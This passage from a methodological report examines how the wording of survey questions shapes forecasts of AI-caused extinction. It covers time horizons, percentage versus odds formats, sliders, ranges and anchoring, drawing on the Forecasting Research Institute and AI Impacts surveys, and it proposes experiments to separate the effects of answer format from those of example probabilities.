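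An earlier YouGov poll set no time limit, and 44% of respondents said extinction by AI was "very" or "somewhat" likely. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future. That is plausible, but the two polls also offered different answer options, and people may choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely". The time limit therefore probably accounts for only part of the gap between 44% and 22%.

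A question can set its time horizon with a date, such as "by 2100", or a length of time, such as "within the next 100 years". A length of time stays the same when a survey is repeated, but the time left before a fixed date gets shorter. When the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, the end of 2030 was just over eight years away. In October 2026, it is just over four years away. Forecasters who assume the same risk every year should therefore roughly halve their answers for 2030, even if their views about AI have not changed.

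For distant dates the difference matters much less. The tournament's experts gave 3% for the 78 years to 2100, which at a constant risk would be 3.8% over 100 years. Converting the period closes less than half of the gap to the researcher survey's 5%. The rest must have another cause, such as the broader outcome that the researcher survey asked about.

### A thousand years

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of joint research and discussion. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the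 next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, divides the thousand years into three periods.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
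| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a median, so the columns needn't add up to 100%, and the sceptics' column adds up to almost 110%. The Institute's 30% for the sceptics is 100% minus their 70% for no bad outcome. Adding the sceptics' probabilities for the three periods instead gives about 40%, the same as for the worried group.

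The two groups expect the risk at very different times. The worried group's estimate averages almost half a percentage point a year before 2100, then drops to 0.03 points a year in the following century. The sceptics' estimate stays at about 0.1 points a year for two centuries and then declines. A question that stops at 2100 therefore includes around nine-tenths of the total risk the worried group expects, but only a fifth of what the sceptics expect.

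Both groups were almost equally confident (about 90%) that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy the systems widely. One of them said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

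The longer horizon may not be the only reason the sceptics' and worriers' forecasts converged, because the outcome changed as well as the period. Forecasts of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 help to separate the two effects. The worried group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, less than five times for the wider set of outcomes by 2100, and 1.3 times for the wider set over a thousand years. By this measure, most of the convergence came from widening the outcome. In percentage points, however, widening the outcome increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrowed it, to 10. Both calculations are correct, so the explanation depends on whether one compares the forecasts by ratio or by difference.

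The study was small, and the organisers selected its participants because they disagreed. Nobody can claim much skill at forecasting the year 3023, and many participants acknowledged this. The results are more useful for interpreting low forecasts for 2100. A sceptic who gives 0.12% may think disaster is unlikely this century but still have quite serious worries about later centuries.

The definitions also raise the question of what has to happen before the deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe if it began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. A question about extinction "by 2100" is less clear about an AI takeover in 2095 that kills the last humans in 2110. Read literally, the question excludes this case, but some respondents will include it because the outcome is already settled by 2100. Question writers should say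 whether the event must begin or end by the deadline.

### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

All of these questions about catastrophe give a period and ask for a probability. A question can also give a probability and ask for a date. AI Impacts uses both formats for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 34 years when the questions fixed the years, and in 17 years when they fixed the probabilities.

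Grace and colleagues used one format for each respondent throughout the survey. For this milestone, the last of the three fixed periods was 40 years instead of the usual 50 because an earlier round had used 40 by mistake and the team kept it for comparison. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The news also had an effect, since even the later of the two 2023 figures is earlier than the 2022 combined figure of 37 years. But someone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from another could easily mistake the change of format for a change of opinion.

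Grace and colleagues don't explain the gap. People may not spread their answers widely enough in either format. For instance, someone might give 20%, 30% and 40% for the three fixed periods, which puts a 50% chance more than 40 years away. Asked when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, the same person might say 5, 15 and 30 years, which puts a 50% chance only 15 years away. Both would be forms of scope insensitivity, the first to the number of years and the second to the probability. This fits the direction of the gap, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

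Each format also produces its own mistakes. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates, such as 40% within 10 years and 30% within 20, and the researchers removed these answers. Seven of the 196 also gave fixed-years answers that added up to exactly 100%, probably because they divided the total among the dates as if the question asked which one was most likely. In the fixed-probabilities format, some people answered "never" or "infinity", which the researchers entered as 100 million years.

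The "never" answers are one reason fixed probabilities are awkward for questions about catastrophe. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 5% can't name a year by which it reaches 10%. The format would need much lower thresholds, such as "By what year, if ever, will the chance that AI has caused human extinction reach 1%?"

The fixed-years group gave machine intelligence less chance of arriving by any date around the middle of the range than the group asked for dates. If naming the year has the same effect on catastrophe questions, forecasts of extinction by 2050 or 2100 might be lower than the same people would imply if they were asked for dates. The analogy may be weak, because most researchers expect machine intelligence to arrive eventually and are estimating when, while most think AI will probably never cause extinction.

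The format might also affect catastrophe forecasts indirectly. People who have just said that machines will outperform them in 17 years may then give extinction a higher probability than people who have just said 34 years. AI Impacts could check this with its existing data, because it randomly assigned the two formats and then asked both groups about extinction.

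## Choosing between percentages, odds and ranges

After choosing the outcome and the period, the writer of a question has to choose the form of the answer. Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask for a percentage. They could also ask for odds such as "1 in 1,000", a mark on a line, a choice among ranges, or a comparison with a risk of known size. For very small probabilities, the form may affect the answer more than any change to the outcome or the period.

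### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction, and a survey asks for a whole number between 0 and 100. They can type 1, which is a thousand times more than they believe, or 0, which means extinction is impossible. Some surveys define zero this way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, told respondents that 0% means the event is certain never to occur. A careful person who reads such an instruction and assumes only whole numbers are allowed can't answer less than 1%.

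Allowing decimals solves part of the problem. The tournament's participants used them freely. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2030, as Hadshar reports it, was 0.0001%, and the college graduates' median was 0.001%. But these figures look almost the same on a page, although one is ten times the other, and a respondent who drops a zero by accident may never notice. Some people struggle with percentages altogether. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online survey of Americans, had to exclude respondents who typed numbers above 100.

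People also have trouble deciding what the small number should be. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute about its plans after the XPT tournament, describes two opposite mistakes. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but when asked to think about it, they give it far too much weight. The post calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist's idea that measuring a thing disturbs it. A survey question about extinction makes people think about it, so they are more likely to overstate the probability than understate it. They can also understate a risk while thinking about it, as Rodriguez did when her guess about bee stings was at least twenty times too low.

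Practice doesn't help forecasters much with very small probabilities, because they get almost no feedback on rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens (0.999^1,000). If the true chance is 0.2%, there is still a 14% chance that none happens. A record with no events is therefore only weak evidence that 0.1% is right rather than 0.2%. To test a "1 in a million" forecast, she would need millions of cases.

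Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved quickly, which limits what those records can show. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors criticised forecasting tournaments as a poor way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that assessing extreme risks was never the goal. They designed the programme to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required such questions.

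Small differences at the bottom of the scale matter for policy, since a risk of 0.001% is a thousand times a risk of 0.000001%. According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell the two apart, governments should treat the smaller risk as the larger one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, thought that people whose true belief is 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, because they rarely think about anything less likely, but that few people make the reverse mistake.

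### Converting between percentages and odds

Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the X in "1 in X", so a 5% chance is 1 in 20 and a 0.38% chance is about 1 in 263. The table gives some of the tournament's results, and some of the examples the Institute showed to the graduates, in both forms.

| Percentage | Odds | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | Extinction from any cause by 2100, graduates asked for a percentage |
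| 3% | 1 in 33 | Extinction by AI by 2100, AI experts |
| 2% | 1 in 50 | Extinction by AI by 2100, graduates asked for a percentage |
| 0.38% | 1 in 263 | Extinction by AI by 2100, superforecasters |
| 0.00033% | 1 in 300,000 | A person's lifetime risk of dying from lightning |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | Extinction by AI by 2030, superforecasters |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | A random newborn becoming US president |
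| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | Extinction from any cause by 2100, graduates asked for odds |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | Extinction by AI by 2100, graduates asked for odds |

Strictly speaking, "1 in 20" is a probability. The equivalent odds are 1 to 19, meaning one chance that the event happens to nineteen that it doesn't. Most survey researchers and forecasters use "odds" loosely for both. For rare events the difference is tiny, since a probability of 1 in 1,000 equals odds of 1 to 999.

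The "1 in X" format can mislead people because a larger X means a smaller chance. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises communicators not to compare risks with different denominators. Readers who see 1 in 500 next to 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is larger than 500. Respondents who fill in X themselves could make the same mistake and enter a larger number to express more concern.

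Researchers also have to convert "1 in X" answers to probabilities before averaging them. Suppose three people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million. The mean of the three probabilities is about 3.4%, or 1 in 30. Averaging the three values of X instead gives 1 in 333,670, which is about 11,000 times lower. The median is safer because sorting the answers by X only reverses their order by probability, so the middle stays the same.

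### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The best-known test of the answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its forecasting tournament. Alongside the tournament, the Institute asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction by AI. The 5% figure fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

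The Institute ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning and a newborn becoming president, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. Their estimates of catastrophe also fell sharply.

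The median for extinction by AI therefore fell 600,000-fold, close to the 750,000-fold drop for extinction from any cause.

The change also reverses how the graduates compare with the superforecasters. Answering in percentages, the graduates put the risk of extinction by AI about five times as high as the superforecasters did, but answering in odds, they put it more than 100,000 times lower. A newspaper could use this survey to report either that the educated public fears AI more than professional forecasters do or that it hardly fears AI at all.

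The ratio of the graduates' median for AI to their median for all causes changed little with the format. It was 40% when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. These ratios compare medians of separate sets of answers, so individuals may not have reasoned this way. As a group, though, the graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of them is. Researchers can therefore put more trust in a ranking of risks from such a survey than in the probabilities themselves.

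### What the experiment can't show

The form of the answer and the examples changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The answers given as odds were, however, close to the odds of the rarest events on the page.

Everyone gave a percentage first and odds in a follow-up. If a wish to be consistent influenced them, it would have kept their second answers near 5%, and the true effect would be even larger than the measured one. But a researcher who asks again with a list of rare events may also seem to be hinting that the first answers were too high. A second group that answered in percentages both times would have shown how much people change their answers simply because they are asked twice. Still, ordinary second thoughts seem very unlikely to move a median 750,000-fold.

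The Institute describes the people in the follow-up as "respondents of the same sample", which doesn't make clear whether all 912 came back. Dropouts can't explain much of the fall in the median, though losing the more worried people would have lowered it without anyone changing their mind. For dropouts alone to cause the fall, at least half of those who returned would have to have thought all along that extinction was less likely than a particular baby becoming president.

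No record can show which answer is closer to the truth, but there is reason to think that 1 in 15 million is too low for extinction from all causes. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes extinction within a century at about 1 in 1 million. If that is roughly right, the risk from asteroids alone up to 2100 is more than ten times what the graduates gave for all causes together, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. No natural record sets a similar minimum for extinction by AI. And even if 1 in 15 million is too low, that doesn't show that 5% is right.

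Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," and added that the tournament's own figures could be too high or too low.

### The dispute over what it means

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called the result strong evidence that people's answers are pulled towards whatever numbers the question brings to mind. The pull could go both ways, since a person asked for a percentage will think of numbers from 1 to 99. The commenter asked whether the format had produced the high estimates of extinction by AI, and whether experts and superforecasters would show the same effect.

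In the same discussion, people suggested ways the format could matter even without the examples. One pointed out that we mostly see odds used for very unlikely things, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events that could go either way, such as an election. A percentage scale may therefore make extinction seem like the second kind of event. To this commenter, "0.1%" also sounds like a low estimate of extinction, while "1 in a thousand" sounds like a high one. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would then sincerely choose a small-sounding percentage in one format and a large-sounding X for "1 in X" in the other.

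An employee of the Institute, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that its size had surprised them all. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the question would influence their answers less, and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than educated members of the public.

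The critic accepted that the effect would probably be smaller, but answered that an effect well below six orders of magnitude could still be large. Suppose that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Both effects would be far smaller than the graduates', as the employee predicted. But the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The risk would look tiny, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would nearly disappear. These numbers are only an illustration, but a smaller effect isn't reassuring until someone measures how much smaller it is.

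The employee's argument is more convincing about the experts than about the superforecasters. Someone who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 10% will probably write "1 in 10" when asked for odds. Many superforecasters had no such figure ready. Superforecasters are good with probabilities, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers were mostly well away from zero.

Katja Grace discusses the same result in the AI Impacts FAQ because it suggests that AI researchers who answer 5% may mean something much smaller. She gives several arguments against this interpretation.

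Grace's first argument is that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents who write 5% are rounding a tiny number they already have in mind. It is weaker against the idea that many respondents have no number in mind and produce one to fit the scale in front of them. By Grace's own reasoning, the graduates' 5% can't have been a rounded version of 1 in 15 million, yet their median moved from one to the other.

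Grace also notes that many researchers answered 10%, 50% or more. If those who answered 5% actually believe the probability is below 1%, she asks, do those who answered 10% believe it is below 2%, and what do those who answered 50% believe? It would be strange for the large answers to be sincere and the answers around 5% to be confused. This argument makes it unlikely that a whole-number scale distorts only the small answers. It doesn't rule out that the percentage format raises everyone's answers, because that would make the 50% answers too high as well.

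Researchers who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than other researchers. This is the best-supported argument against the idea that exposure to rare events lowers people's estimates for good, since those who have thought longest about AI risk should have met such examples and lowered their estimates. But worried people are more likely to spend time on the subject in the first place, which could hide a fall caused by thinking about it. People can also read about AI risk for years without ever comparing it with the chance of being struck by lightning. The data therefore make a fall of several orders of magnitude among well-informed researchers unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

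Finally, Grace points out that she knew of only one observation of the effect, and that even if others repeat it, answers given as odds might be no more reliable than ordinary ones. Both points are fair, but the first also means that nobody has shown the effect is absent among AI researchers. Every round of the survey by Grace and her colleagues has asked for probabilities in the usual way. Asking a random tenth of respondents for odds instead would do more to settle the question than any of these arguments.

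### What researchers have tried since

The Forecasting Research Institute took the result as a reason to study small probabilities directly. In September 2023, Morris described two tests for well-paid top forecasters. One would check whether their judgments of very unlikely events are consistent, and the other would check whether the judgments are accurate, using simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities. The Institute was also starting to test new ways of asking, including comparisons with known risks.

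Grace wrote her FAQ about two years later, after the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey had come out, and still knew of no other case of the graduates' result. The Institute's researchers have meanwhile studied a related problem. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast uncertain quantities in two formats. In the probability format, forecasters are given a value and estimate how likely the quantity is to fall below it, while in the quantile format they are given a probability and estimate the value. The fixed-year and fixed-probability questions in the researcher survey differ in the same way.

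Their design is a good model for repeating the extinction experiment. Each participant answered two sets of six questions in the first of seven surveys, and the same sets again in the fifth survey with the formats reversed. The researchers also randomized the order of the question sets. Reversing the formats lets an analyst separate the effect of format from the effects of time and practice. The questions were not about rare events, though, so the study doesn't show what the graduates would have done.

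Three years after the Institute announced its plans, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists elicitation methods among the open questions. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also names the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle to using formal models of AI risk.

### Sliders

A slider saves respondents from typing and prevents answers above 100%, but an ordinary slider can't record very small probabilities. If the slider is 500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, so a respondent can't mark anything between 0 and 0.2%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, which is 2,000 times smaller than the lowest nonzero answer such a slider allows.

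The nearest evidence on how people use such a scale comes from medicine. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from experts on the disease. The researchers asked them to mark several probabilities on a horizontal line marked 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look pleasing. They knew the disease well, and few of the probabilities were so tiny that patient records could not inform them. A survey respondent who has to place human extinction on an empty line has even less to go by. However, the experts marked several answers on one line, so a survey that gives each question its own slider should avoid the spacing problem.

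A logarithmic slider gives every factor of ten the same length, so 1 in 10 is as far from 1 in 100 as 1 in 1 million is from 1 in 10 million. This gives people room to express very small probabilities. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005), written by a physics laboratory employee, proposes a single scale for telling the public about very unlikely results of scientific research. Ritchie argued that ordinary people can't easily compare risks when scientists give some as negative powers of ten and others as "one part in a thousand". His scale was for reporting probabilities that scientists had already worked out, so the proposal is not evidence that people can use such a scale to form their own.

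### Ranges

With ranges, respondents choose among options such as "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000". This is quick and doesn't demand more precision than people have. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for assessing AI risks that gives results as bands and records the assumptions behind them. A band is often enough for someone who only has to decide whether a risk is above or below a limit.

The weakness of ranges is that the researcher chooses them. A respondent with no opinion might always pick the middle option. If the list divides 0 to 100% into five equal ranges, that option is 40–60%. If the list has nine options, starting with "1 in 1 to 1 in 10", falling by a factor of ten each time and ending with "less than 1 in 100 million", it is "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000". These answers differ by a factor of at least 4,000. The audience at the Harvard event, which answered in ranges, gave a median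 of 40–60%, the centre of the percentage scale. Many of them were probably sincerely worried, but the result would have looked the same if a few dozen people with no opinion had picked the middle option.

Pinsent suggested that the Institute combine ranges with a number. Respondents first choose an order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down to a single number. The first step makes them notice that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million are different answers, which a percentage box does not do, and the second gives the researcher a usable figure. The list in the first step still biases answers towards its middle, so at least some respondents should see it in reverse order or with different end points.

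### Comparison with known risks

A respondent may find it easier to judge whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than death by lightning than to give a number without a reference point. Psychologists who study how people perceive brightness or loudness have long asked for such comparisons, and Morris proposes them for small probabilities. If the researcher has ten known risks in order of size, four questions are enough to find where the respondent's estimate falls among them. The first question compares extinction with a risk near the middle of the list, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions.

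Comparing AI catastrophe to another risk only works if the respondent knows how large the other risk is. If Rodriguez had said that extinction by AI was about as likely as death by a bee or wasp sting, the researcher would have recorded the true risk of a fatal sting, 1 in 50,000, when she meant less than 1 in 1 million. Printing the true figure removes that error, but it also gives the respondent a number that could anchor their answer. Pinsent preferred order-of-magnitude steps partly because they don't depend on what people know about lightning.

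The comparison is also hard to interpret. A 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of death by lightning means that about one person in a group of 300,000 will die that way. Humanity either goes extinct by 2100 or it doesn't, so there is no group to count. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that counts of this kind may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. However, the cancer specialists had trouble with counts even when the group was 100 patients with the disease they treat. Imagining 10 million possible futures and counting those in which everyone dies is much harder.

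The researchers in the cancer project also tried an older method from decision theory, in which respondents choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. The researcher adjusts that chance until the respondent has no preference, and takes the result as the respondent's probability for the event. The specialists found many of these lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and the method took far too long for thousands of probabilities. A bet on human extinction has the further problem that nobody would be alive to collect the prize.

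### Which format to use

No experiment has compared all of these formats on questions about AI catastrophe, so the advice here is based partly on the studies above and partly on arithmetic. The advice depends on how large the question writer expects most answers to be.

| Expected answer | Suggested format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | A percentage in whole numbers | People who are unsure may choose 50% |
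| 1% to 10% | A percentage, with a note that decimals and numbers below 1 are allowed | People who believe much less may still type 1% |
| 0.01% to 1% | A count out of a fixed number, such as "how many in 100,000" | Hard to imagine for an event that can happen only once |
| Below 0.01% | Order of magnitude first, then a number within it | The list of options suggests an answer |

The questions about AI catastrophe don't fit neatly into any row. Among superforecasters in the tournament, the highest probability given for extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. When beliefs may differ that much, the best choice is to give a percentage box to a random half of the respondents and the order-of-magnitude steps to the other half, and to publish both medians. Readers can have some confidence in either median if the two agree, and they should know if the two are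 far apart.

Whatever the format, the survey can repeat each answer in another form before accepting it: "You answered 2%. That is 1 in 50. Would you like to change it?" *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers the same figure in several forms, and this would probably help respondents too. It would at least catch dropped zeros and cases where someone raised the X in "1 in X" by mistake. The message should not compare the figure to lightning strikes or lotteries, since that would bring back the problem of examples.

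People who think the event is impossible also need a way to answer. They can type 0 in a percentage box, but their answers then look the same as those of people who rounded a small number down to 0. In the "1 in X" format, no value of X means "never", so people who think the event is impossible have to make up a huge number. Separate options for "impossible" and "possible, but less than 1 in 1 billion" would distinguish the two groups.

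## Example values, background material and the order of questions

Respondents may see numbers in the instructions, examples and earlier questions, and many have already read figures elsewhere. Any of these numbers can act as an anchor, pulling answers towards it even if it has nothing to do with the question.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The estimates differed by about a third as much as the anchors did, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Paying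 people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Anchoring has survived replication better than many findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated several well-known experiments with about 6,300 people in 36 samples. Their four anchoring questions, on quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, all produced larger effects than in the original study.

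Experts are also influenced by numbers they see before making an estimate. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale let estate agents inspect a house and gave them different listing prices for it. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, though few mentioned it as a reason. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five. Both studies were small, but their participants were answering questions from their own field, whereas AI researchers have much less to go on when they estimate the chance of extinction.

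These effects are still far smaller than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates. The wheel changed answers by less than a factor of two, whereas the graduates' median fell 750,000-fold. Anchors may be far stronger when people have no idea of the right order of magnitude, or the change from percentages to odds may have caused much of the drop.

### Where anchors come from

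The most visible anchors in questions about AI risk are the example probabilities in the instructions, such as the probability of death by lightning that the graduates saw. The ends of a scale and the options on a list are less obvious anchors. For example, AI Impacts asks researchers how likely the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is to be broadly correct, and offers ranges as answers. The median answer was "41–60%" in every round from 2016 to 2023. Respondents with no opinion may be choosing this option because it is in the middle. But the range may also be what researchers believe, since the probabilities they typed for explosive progress lay on both sides of 50%.

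Surveys can also expose respondents to other people's estimates, through briefing material or press coverage. The paper on AI Impacts' first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and the invitation to the 2023 survey linked to earlier rounds. Some respondents probably knew that 5% was the usual answer before they gave theirs. Publicity can't entirely explain the figure, because the median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, before there was an earlier round to read about. In the FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace adds that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence, and that answers hardly changed in 2023, when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six and so reached many people who had not seen it before. That is good evidence that memories of earlier rounds aren't driving the result, but researchers who never received the survey may still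 have read headlines about it.

### The earlier estimates in the tournament

The Institute gave participants in its persuasion tournament background documents that included earlier estimates of the risk. For AI, the documents listed seven figures from forecasts and surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The sources included Toby Ord and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power. The list was in the question's documentation, so participants could apparently read it before making the private forecasts that opened the tournament.

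A reader of the Institute's report noticed that four of the seven listed figures were identical, and that the AI experts' final median for extinction by 2100, 3%, was close to them. He suspected that the experts were reluctant to stray far from the list. The superforecasters had the same list but ended at 0.38%, a thirteenth of the repeated figure. He thought that they were better at resisting anchors and that they had noticed most of the estimates came from one community.

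This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that many of the experts came from the same community as the people on the list, so they may already have agreed with it. The individual answers also fit badly with a strong anchor, since the 29 AI experts' forecasts for 2100, apart from two very low ones, were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Karger and colleagues also report that four months of discussion moved neither the experts nor the superforecasters much, although each group could see what the other believed.

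The experts disagreed far more about 2030 than about 2100, with answers for 2030 spanning about ten orders of magnitude. Ord's figure is for the next century and Carlsmith's is for 2070, so neither is an estimate for 2030. The published estimates may therefore have narrowed the range for 2100, but this evidence is weak because very small probabilities tend to differ by large factors whether or not anyone has seen an anchor.

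Participants described two other ways the documents may have influenced them. One, who had put extinction by AI at 22%, believed that many others took Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to go above it. This would affect only those who privately thought the probability was above 10%. Another estimated that about an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's calculation and filled in their own numbers. These people could have ignored Carlsmith's 5% and still ended up near it because they reasoned in the same steps.

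All participants had the same documents, so the tournament can't show how much any of this mattered. To find out, the Institute could have shown the list to a random half of the participants, or shown it to everyone only after their first forecast.

### An experiment to separate format from examples

Readers have tended to attribute the graduates' result to either the odds format or the examples. Grace and colleagues say the examples caused it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some participants blamed the format, while another expected the examples to matter more and offered a small bet on it.

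A two-by-two experiment would settle this. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to answer either in percentages or as "1 in X", and to see either examples of rare events or no examples. Each respondent would answer only once, so nobody could try to match or correct an earlier answer.

The Institute has results for only two of the four combinations: 5% for percentages without examples, and 1 in 15 million for odds with them. Results for percentages with examples and odds without them would help distinguish between the competing explanations, which predict different answers in those cases.

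| Explanation | Percentage, with examples | Odds, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| The examples cause the fall | About 1 in 15 million | About 5% |
| The format causes the fall | About 5% | About 1 in 15 million |
| Each causes half of it | About 1 in 17,000 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Either is enough alone | About 1 in 15 million | About 1 in 15 million |
| Only the combination works | About 5% | About 5% |

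In the third row, "half" means half in orders of magnitude. Each change divides the answer by about 870, so both together divide it by roughly 750,000. The researchers should choose this measure before they see the data. In percentage points, the first change would lower the answer from 5% to 0.006%, and the second could lower it by at most another 0.006 points, so two equal effects would look as if the first had made the second unnecessary.

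The experiment needn't be very large. Suppose the answers within each group had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, which would be a huge spread. With 200 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two, so a thousandfold effect would be unmistakable.

The format of the examples could also change their effect. People answering in percentages would read that the lifetime risk of death by lightning is 0.00033%, and some of them won't grasp how small that is. If the examples had less effect in this group, the reason could be that people didn't understand the numbers. The researchers could check by asking afterwards which of two listed events was more likely.

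One participant in the forum discussion proposed a useful third kind of page, which would show common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5 and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The answers could then be compared with those from a page showing rare events as percentages. If common examples left the answers near 5% and rare ones lowered them to one in millions, the cause would be the size of the example probabilities rather than the mere presence of examples.

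Even then, the examples might be informing people instead of biasing them. Someone who has never thought about probabilities below 1% learns from the lightning figure that they can be useful, and may revise a careless answer for a good reason. To test this, a survey could show one group a list that ends at 1 in 100,000 and another group a list that ends at 1 in 1 billion. Both lists include probabilities far below 1%, so people who were only learning to use small numbers should answer similarly after seeing either one. If the groups' medians differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, respondents are basing their answers on where the list ends.

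The experiment could also include Karger's accuracy check by asking all four groups about bee and wasp stings, which would have to be left out of the examples.

### Everyday risks before extinction

Earlier questions can influence an answer even if they contain no numbers. The 2023 researcher survey happened to include a test of this. A random half of the respondents, 1,345 people, first rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios, including false information, economic inequality and biased systems, deserved over the next thirty years. Everyone was then asked about long-run impact, in the first question to mention extinction. The question about the probability of extinction or disempowerment came at the end.

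The effect could go either way. Someone who has just considered eleven harms may find it easier to imagine AI causing a disaster, especially since one of them involved dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Alternatively, extinction may seem far-fetched after deepfakes and unfair hiring software, or people may feel they have already expressed their worries. If respondents reacted differently from one another, the average might hide both effects.

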